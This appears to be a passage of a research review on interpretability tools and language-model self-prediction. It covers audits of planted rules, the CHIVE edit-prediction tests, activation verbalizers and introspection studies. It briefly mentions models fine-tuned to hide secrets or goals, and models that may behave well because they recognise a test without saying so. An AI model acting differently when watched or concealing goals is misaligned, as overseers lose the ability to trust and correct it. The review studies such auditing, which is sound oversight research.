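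One of the models that evaluated car listings approved a car only if it was used. Relevance patching gave its highest score to the car's condition. A sparse autoencoder returned features for BMW, car models and vehicle safety. These features respond to the text of the listing, which the predictor already had, whether or not they affect the decision.

Relevance patching was better at finding the right fields than its accuracy suggests. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields named in each predicted rule with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. The score was 78% with relevance patching, 68% for tree voting and 62% for the language model alone. A rule also needs the right thresholds, and relevance patching gave little help with those. F1 may be more relevant than accuracy for an auditor who only wants to know whether a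 model uses a forbidden factor.

The setting is artificial, with labelled fields and one small model. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes the failures more worrying, since tools that fail on simple planted rules are unlikely to work on harder cases. That argument applies less clearly to sparse autoencoders, which learn their features from the original model and may fit a fine-tuned one poorly. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning might have kept those features valid, but it did not improve the autoencoders' results.

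### Predicting the effect of edits to real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, called CHIVE, is the source of the investigation into the misread random-number function. It produces test questions in five steps:

1. Collect 30 responses from the target model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have a language model flag an unexpected behaviour and write a Yes/No question that identifies it in a response.
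3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collect 30 new responses to each version.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.
5. Select up to two edits that changed the behaviour and up to two that did not.

Karvonen and colleagues turn each selected edit into a claim that the edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They drop cases in between, which makes sense because the difference between two batches of 30 responses can have a standard error of up to 13 points.

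After further filters for vague causes, unrepeatable results and edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims remained for Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 for Qwen3-8B. The baseline predictor reads the conversation and the claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. The other predictors do the same but may also query one of three tools up to five times:

- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
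- A **natural-language autoencoder** describes an activation in free text.
- A **sparse autoencoder** lists the most active features, each with a short description.

The tools could only read the internals, because a predictor that could change the prompt could run the experiment itself, and one that could change activations could come close to doing so.

The table gives AUROC for Gemma 3 27B with three different predictors, where 0.5 is guessing.

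| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. That drop reflects how badly Gemini handled the tools' output, so it doesn't measure how much information the output contained.

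The tools also did not help with Qwen3-8B, including when it reasoned before answering. More tool calls, more activations per call and an overnight automated search for better prompts made no difference. A test of this size could miss a gain of 0.01 in AUROC, but probably not one of 0.05.

### Why accurate readings did not help

The tools did change the predictor's answers, in one case from right to wrong. Gemma had to retrieve the goals of a streaming channel that the user had not named, and it filled in "xqc", which is the name of a famous streamer but was also the default value in the description of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Given only the conversation, the predictor gave slightly better than even odds that changing this default would change Gemma's answer, and it did. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. The predictor treated these as evidence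 that Gemma had chosen a celebrity, and switched to predicting that the answer would stay the same.

In another case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The edit added a reminder that a chatbot has to reply in natural language. None of the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly predicted that the reminder would have no effect.

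Errors and successes like these roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder's output made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would do nothing. The model's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones, so its overall accuracy dropped by about two points.

Karvonen and colleagues then looked in the autoencoder's output for statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour, and found one for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The frequency of these clues predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, so a study without a baseline could have reported that the tool's output was informative. Predicting from the conversation alone gave 0.77, and adding the clues raised this by 0.001, so they contained almost no information about the answer that the predictor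 lacked.

Earlier studies reported clear gains from the same kinds of tools when the target was a model fine-tuned to hide a secret or an unusual goal. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a model has active concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually in the prompt, along with many other things. *Pando* fits this account. Its rules are planted, but they concern fields that every input mentions, and most readouts of activations failed there too.

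The study leaves out gradients, an obvious tool to test because they estimate how the output depends on the input. Calculating a gradient does not change the prompt or the activations, and *Pando* allows it, though one could object that it is close to running the experiment because a gradient predicts the effect of a small edit. Comparing gradients with these three tools on the CHIVE claims would show whether white-box tools fail in general or only these three do.

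Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to answer their questions, because running the edit is easier. They use the questions as a substitute for cases that nobody can check, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The tools also gave no uplift on the 4,433 unfiltered claims for Gemma, so the filters don't explain the result.

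Some researchers value these tools for suggesting hypotheses, not for choosing between them, but that use also needs a baseline. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two Claude models, both trained before the cases were published, for five guesses. For every model and case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. There were only four cases, and the descriptions may have helped the models because they were written by people who already knew the causes. Still, a claim that a tool discovered a cause is much stronger if a capable model could not have guessed that cause from a description of the behaviour.

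### Descriptions that come from the wrong model

A further problem with tools that describe activations in words is that the language model writing the descriptions, known as the *verbalizer*, may report its own knowledge instead of the target model's. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two such tools in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts one activation into an ordinary language model, and LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations from the whole text.

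They began with six sets of questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate these tools, such as which currency a given country uses. The baseline was the same language model given the original text instead of the activations. These are the average scores:

| Target model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

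The text-only baseline matched or beat both tools on average, although LIT scored higher on some sets. These tests compare the verbalizer's answer with the true answer, not with the target model's answer. A verbalizer that has learned that the dollar is the American currency can answer correctly as soon as it detects that the text mentions the United States.

Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 0.64. So a tool could score well on these questions by recovering the text and ignoring everything the target model did with it.

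To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, the attributes matched what each person's name might suggest, and LIT identified the right country for 72% of people. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, this dropped to 3%. When they invented the attributes too, both tools scored zero on every question.

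The reverse experiment used a verbalizer that had learned the invented facts and a target model that had not. The tools scored between 12% and 50%, although a faithful description should have contained none of these facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But even a lucky guess must have come from the verbalizer, because the target model had never encountered the invented values.

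The zero scores are harder to interpret because the tools may have missed facts that were in the activations, or the activations may not have contained them. In a related experiment, a simple classifier trained on the target model's activations got only 18% to 38% of the attributes right, which is weak evidence that they were readable. Both tools are also older than the activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders in the CHIVE study, and the models had only 8 billion parameters. The controls are still worth copying. A text-only baseline takes minutes to run, and using a verbalizer that lacks the relevant knowledge shows whether the tool's output comes from the target model's activations or from the verbalizer itself.

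### When the record cannot settle the question

The argument for reading a model's internals is strongest when its recorded answers contain no evidence about the behaviour of interest. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, valid strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were properly nested, while invalid strings had neither property. Counting the parentheses and checking the nesting gave the same answers on this data, so a model could learn either rule.

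The two rules give different answers for the string ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not properly nested. All the models were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, but they disagreed on strings like this one. Most followed one of the two rules, and a few judged a string by its first symbol.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, the units that control how much a model draws on each part of its input. On ordinary strings, some heads tracked the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. A similar pattern appeared in 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions. Those models could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one.

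The experiment was designed to make past answers a poor baseline, so the stronger comparison is with predictions based on how each model was trained. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule and never had these heads, so the number of layers alone predicts part of the result. But the association also held separately among two-layer and three-layer models, and Li, Kaufmann and colleagues report that attention patterns improved predictions beyond what the training settings allowed. This is evidence that a model's internals can contain information missing from the record of its answers and training.

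A single test string would often reveal it too, so the tool has a practical advantage only if nobody knows which unusual inputs to try, or if trying them is dangerous or expensive. To learn which patterns go with which rule, a researcher also needs many models whose behaviour on unusual inputs is already known, but an auditor usually has only one model.

Heads that predicted the rule did not always carry it out. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced all attention with uniform attention, which removes the pattern. Nesting judgments got worse, as expected, in models with one type of head, but improved in models with the more common type, so those heads had been interfering with the rule they predicted.

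Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite a result that supports causal features more strongly. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar ones better than features without such a role. The two findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues predicted errors, while Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked at differences between models in the rule they learned. Comparing causal with non-causal features helps a researcher decide which features to use, but it doesn't show how much either kind adds to a predictor that sees only inputs and outputs.

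*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a competition that would apply the idea to much more capable models. Entrants would predict whether a model that solved an olympiad mathematics problem would still succeed after changes to the problem, such as different numbers. In a trial with one 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on the model's activations was right 58% of the time and one based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

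None of the three planned baselines uses only inputs and outputs. Štefánik and colleagues expect that a model's visible behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough, but they describe this as an assumption. Testing it would take little work. One classifier could use the text of the problem and the model's written solution, and another could always predict the more common outcome for that model. If either reached 69%, the confidence signals would have added nothing to what a reader could find in the solutions.

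## Testing whether a model predicts itself better than others do

The strongest baseline a researcher can train is a second language model that learns from the target model's inputs and outputs. It gets the same thousands of examples as a simple classifier would, but also has a language model's general knowledge. If the target model trains on the same examples and still predicts itself better, it may be using information that the examples don't contain. Researchers say a model has *privileged access* when it can use information about itself that an outside observer cannot.

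### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the comparison that later researchers have copied and criticised. Their models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are now old, but the design is still in use:

1. Give the target model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence, and record its answer.
2. Extract a property of the answer, such as its second character, whether a number is even, or whether the chosen option favours wealth.
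3. Present the same prompt as a hypothetical case and ask what property the answer would have.
4. Train the target model on 30,000 such questions about itself. This is *self-prediction*.
5. Train another model on the same number and mix of questions about the same target model. This is *cross-prediction*.
6. Test both on six datasets that neither saw in training.

For example, if the target model continues "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction for the second letter is "u". The predicting model has to give this letter without writing "Fuji" first, because Binder and colleagues allowed no written reasoning. They asked for a property of the answer instead of the whole answer because a model could reproduce its whole answer by ignoring the hypothetical wording.

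The baseline was to always guess the most common answer to each type of question. Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%.

| Target model | Accuracy of self-prediction | Accuracy of cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 3.1 70B) |

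Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. The advantage of self-prediction was much smaller for GPT-3.5, at 0.8 percentage points.

The self-trained models also learned roughly how likely the alternative properties of each answer were, even though their training examples gave only the most likely one. On one task about sequences of animals, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The effect was weaker for Llama on other tasks.

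Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. On prompts where this changed GPT-4o's answer, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the model was not just repeating memorised facts about its earlier behaviour.

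The advantage did not extend to every task. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, Llama was right 74.5% of the time, GPT-4o 76.5%, and a constant guess 50%. Models did no better than a constant guess at predicting properties of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally computing the answer and then its property. A model could hardly do this for a whole story, though it could for a single word.

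### Who counts as a fair observer

If self-simulation is the explanation, the target model has an advantage only because it is the model being predicted. If two models answer every hypothetical question by working out what they would say, and they give the same answer to 40% of the prompts, each will predict itself far better than it predicts the other, although neither uses any knowledge specific to the model in the question. An almost identical copy of the target model would predict the target nearly as well as the target does.

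Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore argue that the fair observer is a very similar model. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For each pair of sentences, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two sentences with its reply when asked which was better English. Let *r*(*A*, *B*) be the correlation between model *A*'s replies and model *B*'s probabilities. In simplified form, their analysis is

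*r*(*A*, *B*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × similarity(*A*, *B*) + *b*₂ × same(*A*, *B*)

Here same(*A*, *B*) is 1 if *A* and *B* are the same model and 0 otherwise. Similarity is the correlation between the two models' probabilities. If models had privileged access, *b*₂ would be positive, because a model's replies would match its own probabilities better than similarity alone predicts.

They found no such effect in either the grammar test or a simpler task of choosing the next word. For the grammar test, they used only sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because questions that all models answer alike can't show whether a model predicts itself better than others do.

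This does not refute Binder and colleagues, whose models needed training before they could predict themselves. Song, Mahowald and Hu did no such training, and even a model's correlation with its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25 in the grammar test, so an advantage would have been hard to see. But Song, Mahowald and Hu's objection still holds, because Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity between models. The changed-behaviour test doesn't rule out similarity as the explanation, since the changed model is also most similar to itself. A direct test would train a near-copy of the target model on the target's behaviour and check whether the target still predicted itself better than the near-copy did.

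In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than others do and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned abstractions. But he does not think the results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, instead define the fair observer by how much computation it uses. In their view, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They illustrate the problem with a weaker definition using the example of a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on them overnight, and reports a fever. The report is correct, but anyone could have made it by reading the thermometer.

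This standard is very demanding when applied to predictions of behaviour. An outsider who can run the target model on the original prompt can read off the second character of its answer, which takes no more work than asking the hypothetical question and is far more accurate than 49%. Song, Lederman and colleagues nevertheless cite the results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged access in larger, specially trained models. Those results meet the standard only if the outsider cannot run the target model. A model's self-predictions should therefore be compared with running the prompt when an auditor can do so safely, and with the trained outsider's predictions when running it would be impossible or dangerous.

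Their experiment had models judge whether their own *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the word choice is, was high or low. The models mostly said high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it. The test is difficult because temperature is usually applied only after the network has computed its word probabilities, so a model could detect it only indirectly, for example from unlikely words in its own text.

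### When the input is enough

The best comparison may not need a second language model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two studies in which models had to predict labels computed from their own activations. In one, the model read short descriptions of people's actions, and the label depended on a main direction of variation in its activations. Given the same number of examples, a simple classifier that used only the input embeddings did at least as well as the model.

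In the other study, the label described how strongly a model favoured what it had learned in training or a contradictory claim in the prompt. The classifier saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and never the prompt. It was right 50% and 55% of the time on the two versions of the task, compared with 46% and 54% for Llama 3 70B. The classifier had an advantage, because it could learn from up to 450 examples while Llama had 30. Even so, the names alone contain enough information to match Llama's score, so that score is no evidence of privileged access.

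Singh and colleagues add a second requirement: the model must represent its own states as states, not just use them. They accept that Binder and colleagues' design tests for privileged access, but note that self-simulation would not meet this second requirement. The distinction matters for claims about self-awareness but not for prediction, where a self-report is useful whenever it contains information that the best available observer lacks.

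They also tested claims that models can detect when researchers alter their activations. They added trials that changed only the prompt, telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an internal intervention on these trials too. Even when the models could choose "prompt manipulation" as an answer, they did not reliably distinguish these trials from those with altered activations. The models may therefore have detected only that something was unusual.

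### Training models on the effects of prompt edits

Predictions of second characters are easy to score but have no practical use. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change something the model had just done. The examples came from CHIVE, their system for investigating unexpected behaviour. Qwen3-8B trained on 36,824 claims about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 40,368, with half of each set true. Claude Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger model had investigated itself, so the larger model's gains could not have come from a stronger investigator.

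Both models became much better at judging edits from investigations held out of training, including some based on conversations from a different source. Their final AUROC was within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's, which read the same conversations but had no special training on either model.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested planted hints, which the training had not included. They added either a user's opinion to a story about a personal conflict or a cue, such as a professor's supposed view, to an exam question. In every case, the model had given the hinted answer, and the question was whether removing the hint would change it. Half of the correct answers were Yes, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates.

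| Target model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Training helped in all four tests, but the outsider was still more accurate in three. This was partly because the larger model rarely answered Yes even after training, which lowered its accuracy more than its AUROC. The exam questions also favoured Opus. Hinted answers that a model would have given anyway were more likely to be correct, so a predictor that knows the subject can guess that a wrong answer came from the hint. A rule that predicts Yes whenever the hinted answer is wrong would show how accurate this shortcut is on its own.

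To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about themselves, and trained each on the same number of claims about the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Each test had about 1,400 to 1,500 claims, so it could have missed an advantage of two or three points, but not a 17-point advantage like the one Llama had in *Looking Inward*.

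Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and its predictions were no better. This addresses the possible objection that training changes the target model, so that the recorded answers no longer describe it.

Karvonen and colleagues' result conflicts with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to describe their internal features and how parts of the input influenced their outputs. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. On planted hints, Li, Guo and colleagues found an advantage with the same pair of models that Karvonen and colleagues used. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that with more varied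 questions a model needs more data before an advantage can appear. They could test the second idea by increasing the training data and checking whether an advantage appears.

The length of the behaviour may also matter. A model may be able to work out a short exam answer internally, but many CHIVE claims concern features of long responses. Length could explain the failures on long answers in *Looking Inward*, but not the lack of an advantage in predicting whether Llama would give in to a user.

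Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also report mixed results after training models to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, but a self-prediction advantage appeared when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. Even leading models can fail at this task without special training. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading statement added to a school maths problem would not change their answer, but it did in at least nine of ten trials.

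An outsider can also do better without any training on the target model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models read a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been better at reading the records. But the models also predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's, so much of the useful information in the records may apply to language models in general.

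### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both predictors should learn from the same examples, taken from the same version of the target model. Otherwise, a self-prediction advantage may only mean that the other predictor had less information about the target. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that a model's own explanations may have an advantage over those from other models partly because the model has access to its own reasoning trace. But the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, the only ones in that comparison that do not reason before answering, so the trace cannot explain all of it.

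**Equal capability.** If no equally capable outsider is available, the researcher can test two models in both directions. Let *S*(*A*, *B*) be model *A*'s accuracy in predicting model *B*. The average advantage is then

½ [*S*(*A*, *A*) − *S*(*B*, *A*) + *S*(*B*, *B*) − *S*(*A*, *B*)]

If one model predicts better than the other by the same amount whatever the target, the formula cancels out that difference. The result for Llama and GPT-4o in *Looking Inward* is about 15 points. The formula does not remove the effect of similarity between observer and target, so the researcher still needs a near-copy of the target model as an observer.

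With the 24,000 labelled claims in the CHIVE comparison, it would be easy to train a simple baseline, logistic regression on embeddings of the conversation and the edit. If this baseline did as well as both language models, the models might have learned only which kinds of edits tend to matter. If both models clearly beat it, they would have learned something harder to get from the text, even though neither had privileged access.

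If two models give the same answer to 95% of the questions, one can score 95% at predicting the other by giving its own answers. A model that predicts itself perfectly would then score at most five points higher. If the test includes only Yes/No questions on which the models disagree, the outside model can score 100% by reversing its own answers. On a Yes/No test with equal numbers of agreements and disagreements, both strategies score 50%.
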